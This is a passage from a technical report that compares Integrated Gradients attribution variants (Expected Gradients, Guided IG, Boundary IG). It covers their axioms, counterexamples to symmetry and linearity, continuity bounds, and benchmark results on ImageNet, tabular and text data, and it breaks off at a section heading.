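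To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. They prove that, for smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The mix of paths may depend on the baseline and the input but not on the model. The result extends to ReLU networks if the attributions exist and almost all the paths cross the network's kinks instead of running along them. Their paper leaves open whether the original four axioms force a method to be an average over paths if non-monotone paths are also allowed.

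Two other uniqueness claims, both from 2020, relied on cost-sharing results in the same way and failed for the same reason. A method that gives every change in output the wrong sign is a counterexample to one of them. Both claims hold once non-decreasing positivity is added as a requirement.

The claim about symmetry had a separate gap. Symmetry applies only to features whose values equal each other in both the baseline and the input, so a method could satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and moving $x_1$ first in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Lerma and Lucas with finding counterexamples of this type in 2021.

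*Affine scale invariance* closes the gap. It requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. A path method with this property must use a path of the same shape, apart from stretching, for every baseline and input, so it can't use the straight line when two features happen to be equal and a differently shaped path otherwise.

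Their paper gives four sets of conditions that single out IG:

| Conditions | What the distinctive condition requires |
|---|---|
| Monotone path method, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Changing units does not change the attributions. |
| Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features, attributions from a zero baseline are proportional to the feature values. |
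| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's slope is never below another's, it gets at least as much attribution per unit moved, even when the features belong to different models. |
| A rule for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations | Features share the credit in proportion to their exponents. |

For ReLU networks, the third set of axioms needs either the addition of non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that allows for kinks. The paper proves its result for the fourth set only for smooth models.

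IG satisfies proportionality, unlike the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which features can switch from their baseline values to their input values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, IG gives $(18, 9)$, while the Shapley value gives $(17, 10)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for features of a model.

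The rule for products of powers is debatable too. With a zero baseline, IG gives $x_1$ a 100/101 share of a product such as $x_1^{100}x_2$. They find this fairer than the Shapley value's equal split, because $x_1$ enters the multiplication 100 times. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which is a reasonable argument for equal shares. They doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose, and suggest that people judge whether IG's distinctive axioms suit their problem.

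### The three variants, axiom by axiom

IG satisfies every axiom in the table below. The entries for Expected Gradients follow Lundstrom and colleagues, who restate the axioms for methods that use a distribution of baselines. Many of the other entries, and the worked examples after the table, are this report's own applications of the published definitions and do not come from the papers.

| Axiom | Expected Gradients | Guided IG | Boundary IG |
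|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes, relative to the average output over the baselines | Yes, as for any path | Yes, relative to the output at the boundary point |
| Linearity | Yes, because the baselines do not depend on the model | No, because the path depends on the model | No, because the baseline depends on the model |
| Dummy | Yes, because the feature's slope is always zero | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |
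| Symmetry | Yes, if swapping the two features leaves the reference distribution unchanged | Yes, because equal features have equal slopes and move together | Not always, because the nearest boundary point can treat equal features differently |
| Implementation invariance | Yes, because it uses only gradients | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, if the search for the boundary is exact |
| Affine scale invariance | Yes, if the baselines change units too | No, because the size of a slope depends on the units | No, because the nearest point depends on the units |
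| Non-decreasing positivity | Yes, if the output never falls on the way from any baseline | Yes, because the path is monotone | Yes, if the output never falls on the way from the boundary point |

Expected Gradients is guaranteed to satisfy symmetry only when the features are also interchangeable in the reference distribution. In the running example, baselines $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ gave attributions of $(0.25, 0.75)$, although the function is symmetric and both features equal 1 in the input. The axiom does not apply there because only $x_1$ varies in the reference distribution. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so the axiom rarely constrains attributions on real data.

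The entries for Expected Gradients also describe the exact average. When that average is estimated from random draws, linearity holds exactly only if all the models share the same draws. The argument for linearity does not apply to variants that choose or weight baselines by the model's outputs, such as those of Yang and colleagues and Tran and colleagues.

### How Guided IG loses linearity

Kapishnikov and colleagues do not claim linearity for Guided IG. They mention additivity, the special case of adding two models, as a property worth further study. A simple test takes two models and their sum, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$:

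| Model | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| $10x_1$ | (20, 0) | (20, 0) |
| $x_1x_2 + 10x_1$ | (21, 1) | (22, 0) |

For the product alone, Guided IG moves $x_1$ first, so $x_2$ receives all the attribution. In the sum, the slope in $x_1$ is at least 10, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first, while the slope in $x_2$ is still 0. It then moves $x_1$ a distance of 2 at a slope of 11, which gives attributions of $(22, 0)$. Linearity would require $(20, 2)$.

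This matters when comparing two classes. Suppose class A has the score $x_1x_2 + 10x_1$ and class B has the score $10x_1$. Subtracting B's Guided IG map from A's gives $(2, 0)$, so $x_1$ seems to be the reason the network prefers A. Applying Guided IG directly to the difference in scores, $x_1x_2$, gives $(0, 2)$, which attributes the preference to $x_2$ instead. With IG, both calculations give $(1, 1)$.

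A better rule for adapting the path to the model could not make Guided IG linear. Guided IG satisfies completeness, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. If it were also linear, then by the theorem of Lundstrom and colleagues it would be an average over paths that do not depend on the model, and there would be no point in adapting the path. The same holds for any other method that uses the model to choose a monotone path.

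Boundary IG fails linearity for a similar reason. Suppose the boundary is where the score is 0. At $(1,1)$, the score $x_1$ gets attributions $(1, 0)$ and the score $2x_2$ gets $(0, 2)$. The combined score, $x_1 + 2x_2$, gets $(0.6, 2.4)$ instead of $(1, 2)$ because its nearest boundary point is different.

Boundary IG also depends on the features' units. For the score $3x_1 - 4x_2$ at $(3,1)$, it gave $(1.8, 3.2)$. Measuring $x_1$ in units twice as large changes its value to 1.5 and its coefficient to 6. Boundary IG then gives $(3.46, 1.54)$, so $x_1$ becomes the more important feature.

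### The symmetry claims

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry. If two interchangeable features have the same value at some point on the path, their slopes there are equal, so the method selects both or neither. They therefore stay equal all the way to the input and receive equal attributions. IG's uniqueness result still holds because it covers only paths that do not depend on the model.

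The proof covers only features that have the same value in the baseline and the input. The axiom requires nothing more, so the lopsided result at $(2,1)$ does not contradict the proof.

Wang and colleagues state that Boundary IG satisfies all of IG's axioms, including symmetry. But in the running example, Boundary IG started from the boundary point $(0.9, 0.1)$ and gave attributions of 0.055 and 0.855 to two features that are interchangeable in the model and equal in the input.

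The claim that Boundary IG satisfies symmetry is true only in a narrow sense. The axiom applies only if the two features are also equal in the baseline, and they differ in the baseline $(0.9, 0.1)$. But the user of Boundary IG supplies only a model and an input, and the method produces the baseline, so any asymmetry in the baseline comes from the method. Averaging the attributions over the two equally near boundary points would give $(0.455, 0.455)$ and restore symmetry in this case.

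Wang and colleagues explain symmetry with an example that fixes the baseline at $(0,0)$, so it does not test Boundary IG. They also wrongly say that, for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the straight line gives each feature an attribution of 1. These attributions would sum to 2, but the output changes by only 1. IG is undefined here because the whole line runs along the kink where $x_1 = x_2$ and the partial derivatives do not exist.

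They also report that Adversarial Gradient Integration, Pan and colleagues' curved-path method, fails symmetry. In the running example, however, it gave both features the same attribution, while Boundary IG did not.

### When IG changes gradually

None of these axioms requires similar inputs to get similar attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues prove a separate result about this for IG with a fixed baseline. Suppose that feature $i$ ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$, that its slope is never larger than $M$ in absolute value, and that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Then

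$$|\mathrm{IG}_i(z) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)| \le \Big(M + \frac{b_i - a_i}{2}\,L\Big)\|z - x\|.$$

For $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, $M$, $L$ and the range are all 1, so each attribution changes at most 1.5 times as fast as the input. The actual maximum rate is about 0.7 times. The bound also applies to deep networks, unlike the one-layer bound of Bhusal and colleagues, but only if their gradients change smoothly. Even then, $L$ may be so large that the bound has little practical use.

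The proof works because, at every stage, the points on IG's straight-line paths to two similar inputs are no further apart than the inputs themselves.

With ReLUs, the gradient itself jumps, and IG can jump too. The paper's example is equivalent to $|x_1 - x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$:

| Input | Output | IG |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.001) | 0.001 | (−1, 1.001) |
| (1, 0.999) | 0.001 | (1, −0.999) |

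The two inputs are only 0.002 apart and have the same output, but every attribution changes sign because the lines to the inputs lie on opposite sides of the kink at $x_1 = x_2$, where both slopes change sign. The paper swaps the two signs for $x_1$, but the gap of 2 is correct.

A line from the baseline usually crosses a kink instead of running beside it. But in the networks without bias terms that Hesse and colleagues use, every ReLU's kink passes through the zero baseline, so the path to an input near a kink runs beside it all the way. In these networks, IG can therefore jump wherever the gradient does.

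Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove two kinds of continuity, but both concern changes to the model, so they do not rule out a jump in the attributions when the input changes. For example, if smooth functions replace the ReLUs and get ever closer to them, the IG attributions approach those of the ReLU network, unless the path runs along a kink.

The bound for smooth models also holds for Expected Gradients if the reference distribution does not depend on the input, because it holds for the attributions from each baseline and therefore for their average. Averaging also reduces jumps at kinks. With the four corners of the unit square as baselines, the attribution of $x_1$ in the $|x_1 - x_2|$ example changes from −0.5 to about 0, a jump of 0.5 instead of 2. The jump is smaller because only the path from $(0,0)$ runs beside the kink. If the baselines are spread evenly over the square, the jump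 disappears.

The version by Yang and colleagues has no such guarantee, because it takes its baselines from the cluster that matches the input, and a small change in the input can change which cluster matches.

### Where Guided IG and Boundary IG jump

Guided IG and Boundary IG can jump even when the model is perfectly smooth. For the running example with two inputs close to $(1,1)$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number, the definitions give:

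| Input | IG | Guided IG | Boundary IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1+\delta,\ 1)$ | equal halves of $1+\delta$ | $(0,\ 1+\delta)$ | about (0.055, 0.855) |
| $(1,\ 1+\delta)$ | equal halves of $1+\delta$ | $(1+\delta,\ 0)$ | about (0.855, 0.055) |

IG and Guided IG start from $(0,0)$, and Boundary IG starts from the nearest point with $x_1x_2 = 0.09$. With $\delta = 0.001$, the two inputs are 0.0014 apart, but their Guided IG attributions are 1.4 apart, about 1,000 times as far. This ratio grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, so the local Lipschitz measure has no finite $\lambda$ for Guided IG at $(1,1)$.

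Guided IG's attributions jump because the method first moves the feature with the smallest gradient. As at $(2,1)$, this is the feature with the larger final value, which is $x_1$ at the first input and $x_2$ at the second. One path therefore passes close to $(1,0)$ and the other close to $(0,1)$, although they end at almost the same point.

The jump remains with the practical algorithm. With 200 steps, the first input gets about $(0.005, 0.995)$, and the second gets the reverse. At $(1,1)$ the features stay tied and receive 0.5 each, as symmetry requires, but any small difference between them breaks the tie.

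Boundary IG jumps in the same place because the nearest boundary point switches. That point is near $(0.9, 0.1)$ for the input $(1+\delta, 1)$ and near $(0.1, 0.9)$ for $(1, 1+\delta)$. This can happen wherever two separate parts of a boundary are equally far from an input. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so its nearest point never switches.

Anchors reduce the jump in Guided IG because they force both paths back to the diagonal at regular intervals. As $\delta$ approaches 0, $K$ anchors give the first input

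$$\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2(K+1)},\;\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(K+1)}\right),$$

and the second input gets the same values in reverse. Each attribution therefore jumps by $1/(K+1)$. With 20 anchors the jump is about 0.05 instead of 1, but it is still a jump, and the attributions are now almost those of IG.

Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, can remove the jump. Near $(1,1)$, about half of the copies have the larger $x_1$ and half have the larger $x_2$, and these proportions change gradually as the input moves. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each feature, moving from $(1.001, 1)$ to $(1, 1.001)$ changes the exact average by only about 0.006 per feature. With 50 random copies, however, each attribution has a standard error of about 0.07, so two runs may differ by far more than 0.006.

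Averaging Boundary IG over the exactly nearest points restores equal attributions at $(1,1)$, but the attributions still jump there because an input slightly to either side has only one nearest point. To remove the jump, the average would also have to include points that are almost as near, with weights that change gradually with distance.

A function of two variables can't show how often such jumps occur in real networks or how large they are. With only two features, the choice of which moves first decides how the whole attribution is split. In a photograph, Guided IG selects thousands of pixel values at each step, and a small change in the image may swap only the few near the cut-off, each with a tiny share of the attribution. But every swap changes the gradients at the next point on the path, so small differences could grow.

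In a network with 1,000 classes, many pieces of the decision boundary could be nearly equally close to the image that Boundary IG is explaining. An adversarial attack that only approximates the nearest point may also switch between these pieces when the true nearest point stays on the same one. One could measure the effect by changing an image in ever smaller steps and checking whether the changes in the attributions shrink too. With random attacks, the seed would have to stay fixed so that sampling variation is not mistaken for a jump.

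## Comparative evidence on accuracy

Each of the three variants first appeared in a paper that compared it with IG and some older methods, but not with the other two variants. Later studies fill only part of this gap. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, test both Guided IG and Expected Gradients. Three other studies include only Guided IG:

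- Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, reran IG and Guided IG on ten networks.
- Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, propose a new path and compare it with nine older methods.
- Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compare 11 methods on photographs and medical images.

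None of the four tests Boundary IG, so they add nothing to Wang and colleagues' own results for it.

### Guided IG against Expected Gradients

Murphy and Shrestha's main purpose is to introduce their own method, Reveal-IG. While IG moves a single image from the baseline to the input, Reveal-IG moves a distribution of noisy images, which starts as pure noise and ends as copies of the input with a little noise left. It attributes the change in the network's average output over these images. In the running example, the average of $x_1x_2$ over independent noise is the product of the two means, so if both means move from 0 to 1 together, the attributions are $(0.5, 0.5)$, as with IG.

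The image tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). IG had 50 steps, Expected Gradients had 50 draws from a pool of 100 training photographs, and Guided IG had 200 steps. The table also includes Blur IG, whose path runs from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp one. Higher is better on every measure:

| Measure | IG | Expected Gradients | Guided IG | Blur IG | Reveal-IG |
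|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | |
| Insertion minus deletion, by size | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Insertion minus deletion, positive only | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.234 |
| Share of positive attribution on the object | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.579 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| Correlation with effect of removal | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.080 |
| **ViT-B/16** | | | | | |
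| Insertion minus deletion, by size | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.225 | 0.366 | 0.377 |
| Insertion minus deletion, positive only | 0.209 | 0.198 | 0.243 | 0.269 | 0.495 |
| Share of positive attribution on the object | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.514 | 0.524 | 0.555 |
| Correlation with effect of removal | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.081 |

Guided IG scored higher than Expected Gradients in all eight rows, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of them. Expected Gradients scored slightly higher than IG on two measures and slightly lower on six.

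Guided IG used four times as many gradients as Expected Gradients, so the comparison was not quite even. With 200 draws, Expected Gradients would have less sampling noise and the gap would probably be smaller, but we can't tell from these figures whether it would close.

The last measure is how well the summed attributions of a random group of pixels predict the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. Among the older methods, Guided IG has the highest correlation on the ResNet-50, at 0.036, but this accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation. All the maps are close to useless for predicting the effect of removing a random group of pixels.

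Reveal-IG's large lead depends on how much noise remains at the end of the path. Murphy and Shrestha use noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. With almost no noise (1/256), Reveal-IG's correlation on the ResNet-50 falls from 0.080 to 0.035, and its first insertion-minus-deletion score falls from 0.196 to 0.104, below Guided IG's. Much of the gain therefore comes from explaining the average response to noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. Murphy and Shrestha report that 0.25 worked best on the measures used in the comparison, but they ran Guided IG with its default settings.

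### Guided IG against IG in independent tests

Singhi and Kumari, who had no method of their own to promote, compared Guided IG with IG on ten networks. They used 128 steps, a black baseline, and between 33,000 and 39,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network. Guided IG had a higher insertion score than IG on eight of the ten networks, averaging 0.130 against 0.113. On the Accuracy Information Curve, it scored lower than IG on all ten, averaging 0.088 against 0.139. It also scored lower on all ten when they replaced the curve's estimate of image information with one based on structural similarity.

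Different measures give opposite results for the same maps of the same photographs. In the original Guided IG paper, by contrast, Guided IG outperformed IG on a closely related information curve.

The study's main subject is an add-on called Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which works with any path. At each step it takes the change in output and divides it among the features in proportion to their squared gradients:

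$$\big(f(x_{j+1}) - f(x_j)\big)\, \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_k g_k^2},$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th point on the path and $g$ is the gradient there. How far each feature moved no longer matters. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,1)$, IG gives $(1, 1)$ without the add-on and $(0.4, 1.6)$ with it. Guided IG gives $(0, 2)$ without it and $(0.15, 1.85)$ with it.

IDGI, which changes how each step divides the credit, raised the average insertion score by more than 0.16 on either path, to 0.298 for IG and 0.294 for Guided IG. Changing the path alone had raised it by 0.017. With IDGI, the two paths had nearly equal averages, although IG scored higher on seven networks and Guided IG on the three ResNets.

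Some of the study's figures look odd. Blur IG's insertion score was 0.039 on VGG16 but 0.256 on VGG19, which differs mainly in having a few more layers. IG's score on the accuracy curve roughly doubled from 0.174 on ResNet101V2 to 0.352 on ResNet152V2, while Guided IG's stayed at about 0.15. Singhi and Kumari suspect that some of the anomalies come from residual connections, which let information skip layers. The VGG networks have no such connections, so a difference between runs seems at least as likely an explanation. Guided IG trails on the accuracy curve for every network, so that result does not depend on these cases.

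They also noticed that Guided IG maps differed starkly between a CPU and a GPU. The two processors round numbers slightly differently, and the greedy rule can turn a tiny difference in gradients into a different order of pixels. JPEG compression of the photographs also changed Guided IG's maps more than IG's or Blur IG's.

### The 2026 benchmark

Kowsar and colleagues also tested other people's methods. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, ten medical datasets and three networks: a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. IG and Guided IG both had 50 steps. These are Kowsar and colleagues' results on ImageNet:

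| Measure | ResNet-50: IG | ResNet-50: Guided IG | ViT: IG | ViT: Guided IG | CLIP: IG | CLIP: Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.320 | 0.279 | 0.404 | 0.390 | 0.298 | 0.307 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.143 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| Information curve (higher is better) | 0.422 | 0.401 | 0.556 | 0.577 | 0.482 | 0.399 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
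| Average rank on these four | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Published average rank | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.256 | 0.289 | 0.339 | 0.364 |

Ranks run from 1 to 11. The published average mixes accuracy with stability because it includes sensitivity. It also counts the information curve twice, because the benchmark lists two versions with identical values in every row. Averaging the ranks on the four accuracy measures, with each counted once, gives a tie on the ResNet-50 and a clear lead for Guided IG on the transformer and for IG on CLIP.

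Sensitivity was slightly higher for Guided IG on all three networks. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, had the worst infidelity of all 11 methods on the ResNet-50, but its sensitivity of 0.000 there helped it in the published average.

Guided IG had the lowest (best) deletion score of all 11 methods on both the ResNet-50 and the transformer. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score, but its insertion score of 0.630 was more than twice Guided IG's, so the ranking of these two methods depends on which measure is used.

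Neither Guided IG nor IG was consistently better on the medical images. Measured by insertion score minus deletion score, Guided IG did better on five of the ten datasets with the ResNet-50, and IG did better on the other five. With the transformer, Guided IG did better on six datasets and IG on three, with one tie. The largest gap was on retinal scans with the ResNet-50, where the insertion score was 0.612 for IG and 0.330 for Guided IG.

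Several of these medical tests are weak. On two datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to the same class, and every method scored 0.500 on the information curve. One dataset had only 156 images.

The benchmark also rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This keeps the order of the attributions but turns $(0.25, 0.75)$ into $(0, 1)$. Infidelity compares the size of the attributions with the size of the change in output, so after rescaling it no longer tests the values the methods produce.

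### A better baseline can outweigh a better path

Spectral IG comes from the group that developed Manifold-Aligned Guided IG. It treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and splits it into layers by singular value decomposition:

$$x - x' = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

The layers with large $\sigma_k$ contain the image's broad structure, and those with small $\sigma_k$ contain fine texture and noise. The path adds the layers with large $\sigma_k$ first, with some overlap between layers. The running example has only one layer, so its path is the usual straight line and the result is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

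Kim and colleagues tested IG and Guided IG with 200 steps on three networks and three sets of photographs. With black baselines, Guided IG had a higher insertion-minus-deletion score than IG on all three networks with ImageNet, including 0.251 against 0.159 on the ResNet18. On pets and flowers, Guided IG scored higher than IG in three of six comparisons. The scores for both methods on pets with the ResNet18 match those in the Manifold-Aligned Guided IG paper to three decimal places, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations.

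Their most informative experiment changes only the baseline, on 500 ImageNet photographs with the ResNet18:

| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred input | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

With a black baseline, Guided IG scores 0.098 higher than IG. Switching IG to the blurred baseline raises its score by 0.147, which puts it above Guided IG with the blurred baseline and well above Guided IG with the black one. Guided IG even beats Spectral IG when both start from the average colour. A ranking of paths from a black baseline may therefore reflect how well each path performs with a poor baseline as much as the quality of the path itself.

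Explaining the logit instead of the class probability lowered Spectral IG's score by 0.129 on average. This drop is larger than the gap between IG and Guided IG in any of the nine combinations of network and dataset.

### Results side by side

The table collects tests on ImageNet photographs, including some from earlier sections. Higher scores are better on every measure. A "rival" is someone proposing a different method.

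| Test | Who ran it | Measure | IG | Guided IG | Expected Gradients | Boundary IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapishnikov and colleagues, Inception | Guided IG's authors | Information curve | 0.499 | 0.516 | – | – |
| Henry and colleagues, InceptionV3 | Rivals | Information curve | 0.56 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Singhi and Kumari, ten networks | Independent | Information curve | 0.139 | 0.088 | – | – |
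| Singhi and Kumari, ten networks | Independent | Insertion | 0.113 | 0.130 | – | – |
| Kowsar and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Independent | Insertion minus deletion | 0.265 | 0.241 | – | – |
| Kowsar and colleagues, ViT | Independent | Insertion minus deletion | 0.261 | 0.322 | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues, ResNet18 | Rivals | Insertion minus deletion | 0.159 | 0.251 | – | – |
| Murphy and Shrestha, ResNet-50 | Rivals | Insertion minus deletion | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.085 | – |
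| Murphy and Shrestha, ViT | Rivals | Insertion minus deletion | 0.164 | 0.225 | 0.149 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, VGG-16 | Rivals | Insertion minus deletion | 0.203 | – | 0.263 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet50 | Boundary IG's authors | Energy game | 0.50 | – | – | 0.54 |

Scores can be compared only within a row. On an Inception network, IG's Softmax Information Curve score was 0.499 in the Guided IG paper, 0.56 in Henry and colleagues' test and 0.016 in Singhi and Kumari's. Differences between networks can hardly explain a factor of 30, so the three groups must have computed the curve differently.

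The most consistent finding is that Guided IG has a lower (better) deletion score than IG on ImageNet. This was true of all six networks that Kowsar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested. The original Guided IG paper also reported a lead for Guided IG on the information curve, but in later comparisons IG scored higher on 15 of 17 networks: all ten of Singhi and Kumari's, two of Kowsar and colleagues' three, and three of Henry and colleagues' four.

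On ResNet-50, Guided IG leads on insertion minus deletion in Murphy and Shrestha's test but trails in Kowsar and colleagues'. The two tests used different trained weights, and Guided IG ran with 200 steps in one and 50 in the other. A Guided IG path is longer than the straight line, so 50 steps may be too few.

The comparison between Expected Gradients and IG also varies across tests. Expected Gradients was clearly ahead in Yang and colleagues' test, with only 20 draws, but roughly level with IG in Murphy and Shrestha's. The baseline may explain the difference. Murphy and Shrestha rescale the pixels around their average before applying IG with a zero baseline, so that baseline is probably the average colour rather than black. Dark pixels can then receive attribution under IG too, which removes the main advantage of Expected Gradients.

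### What the measures reward

Insertion and deletion tests use a stand-in for removed pixels, and a method can score better if its path starts from the same stand-in. Murphy and Shrestha's insertion test starts from an image blurred by 10 pixels. They also set Blur IG's maximum blur to 10, because the default of 50 did worse on all their measures. Blur IG's path therefore starts from the same blurred image as the test, which may help explain why the method came first on the ResNet-50 when pixels were ranked by the size of their attribution. Blur IG came close to last when the test used signed subset removal instead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found a similar match between blurred baselines and blurring tests.

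The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole still looks like a dog. The ROAD test reduces this problem by filling the hole with plausible values. On the ResNet18, Guided IG's lead over IG shrank from 0.092 on ordinary insertion minus deletion to 0.025 on ROAD. On VGG16, Guided IG led by 0.041 on the ordinary test but trailed by 0.011 on ROAD.

Kim and colleagues report the two halves of the ROAD score separately. On VGG16, removing the top-ranked pixels first gave a score of 0.025 for Guided IG and 0.049 for IG (lower is better). Removing the bottom-ranked pixels first gave 0.220 for Guided IG and 0.256 for IG (higher is better). Guided IG did better than IG at picking out pixels that the network uses, but some of the pixels it ranked lowest also mattered. We would expect this because pixels that move early on Guided IG's greedy path get little credit,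 even if the network uses them.

Bounding boxes have a different weakness. If a cat fills 60% of its box, a map that marks exactly the cat overlaps the box by 60%, while a map that marks the whole rectangle gets 100%. Kim and colleagues measured overlap with boxes and also how often the strongest pixel fell on the object (the pointing game):

| | IG | Guided IG | Adversarial Gradient Integration |
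|---|---|---|---|
| Box overlap, ResNet18 | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.505 |
| Box overlap, InceptionV3 | 0.485 | 0.422 | 0.502 |
| Pointing game, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| Pointing game, InceptionV3 | 0.561 | 0.622 | 0.567 |

Guided IG's strongest pixel falls on the object more often than IG's, but its box overlap is lower because a concentrated map leaves much of the box empty. On VGG16, Guided IG does worse than IG on both measures. In the paper's own figures, Spectral IG ranks first for box overlap on one network, second on another and third on VGG16, with Adversarial Gradient Integration ahead of it on two. The paper's text, however, states that Spectral IG ranks first on two networks and second on the third.

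Agreement with human annotation can also come from the picture alone, as the edge detector's ROC-AUC scores in the 2021 tests suggested. Murphy and Shrestha's results suggest this too. On the ResNet-50, the plain gradient placed almost as much of its positive attribution on the object as IG did (49% against 52%), although it did far worse on insertion minus deletion. A difference of a few hundredths in agreement with annotation is therefore weak evidence that one method describes the network better than another.

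### Tabular data and text

Murphy and Shrestha also tested Expected Gradients on tables, though not Guided IG. They trained small networks to predict bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality, and explained 1,000 predictions for each. One test reveals the features from the most positive attribution to the most negative, then in the reverse order, and takes the difference between the areas under the two prediction curves. A large difference means that the signs are right:

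| Dataset | IG | Expected Gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| House prices | 2.23 | 2.13 | 2.35 |
| Wine quality | 1.37 | 1.12 | 1.51 |

On all three datasets, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by switching features on and off, ranked first, and Expected Gradients ranked below IG. In other tests, which kept or replaced the top 20% of features, Expected Gradients did slightly better than IG on bicycle rentals and slightly worse on wine.

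This seems to contradict Erion and colleagues' benchmark, in which Expected Gradients outperformed IG. But here IG starts from the training average, so for a linear model it gives the same result as Expected Gradients, but without the sampling noise. The tests that replaced features also used the training average, which suits IG's baseline.

Expected Gradients was also much less stable than IG. Small changes to the input changed its attributions two to six times as much, relative to their size. If each explanation used fresh random baselines, part of that change came from the draws rather than the input.

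For text, Kim and colleagues ran a pilot on 500 examples from each of two sets of film reviews, testing IG but none of the three variants. On the shorter reviews, IG scored 0.272 and 0.268 with two small language models, while the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.238 with both. On the longer reviews with BERT-large, the simpler method scored higher than IG (0.195 against 0.162). Spectral IG came close to IG only when its settings made the path almost straight, probably because a list of word vectors has no clear counterpart to the broad-to-fine order of a picture.

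These models classify text, and none of the four studies tests attributions for a language model that generates text. Their rankings of the variants on photographs are weak evidence about which one would work best for such a model.

### Cost

The simplest unit of cost is the number of gradients needed for one map:

| Method | Gradients in these tests | Can they run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | – |
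| IG | 50 to 200 | Yes |
| Expected Gradients | 50 for images, 64 for tables | Yes |
| Guided IG | 50 to 200 | No, each depends on the last |
| Boundary IG | 20, plus the boundary search | Only the 20 on the line |
| Reveal-IG | 500 for images | Yes |

Boundary IG's search for a boundary point adds considerable computation. At 20 steps per run, for example, Wang and colleagues' seven runs of projected gradient descent would take 140 gradient evaluations before the two other attacks begin.

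In the Manifold-Aligned Guided IG paper, Guided IG took about twice as long as IG for the same number of steps, and processing IG's steps in parallel would widen the gap. Spectral IG took 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.05 for IG, so a different path need not add much time if it can be determined before the gradients are computed.

Murphy and Shrestha report that IG with 50 steps took 0.165 seconds on the ResNet-50 and Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds. On the bicycle data, IG and KernelSHAP took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while Reveal-IG took 1.5 seconds.

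IG gains little from more steps. In Singhi and Kumari's tests on InceptionV3, its insertion score was 0.129 with 32 steps and 0.135 with 128. They lacked the computing power to repeat this for Guided IG, so it remains unclear how many steps Guided IG needs to justify its extra computation.

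## Comparative evidence on robustness to changed inputs

A clean-looking attribution map can still change a great deal when the input changes slightly. Myana and colleagues measured both noise within the map and sensitivity to input changes for 36 combinations of attribution method and ImageNet network. The noise and maximum-sensitivity rankings had a correlation of 0.91, but both measures improve when all attributions shrink. The noise ranking's correlation with relative input stability, which corrects for the size of the attributions, was 0.52, and it fell to 0.17 when they excluded their own method.

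An attribution map can change because of random noise in the input, an attack designed to alter the explanation, or a second run on the same input. A method may handle one of these well and another badly.

### Guided IG under random noise

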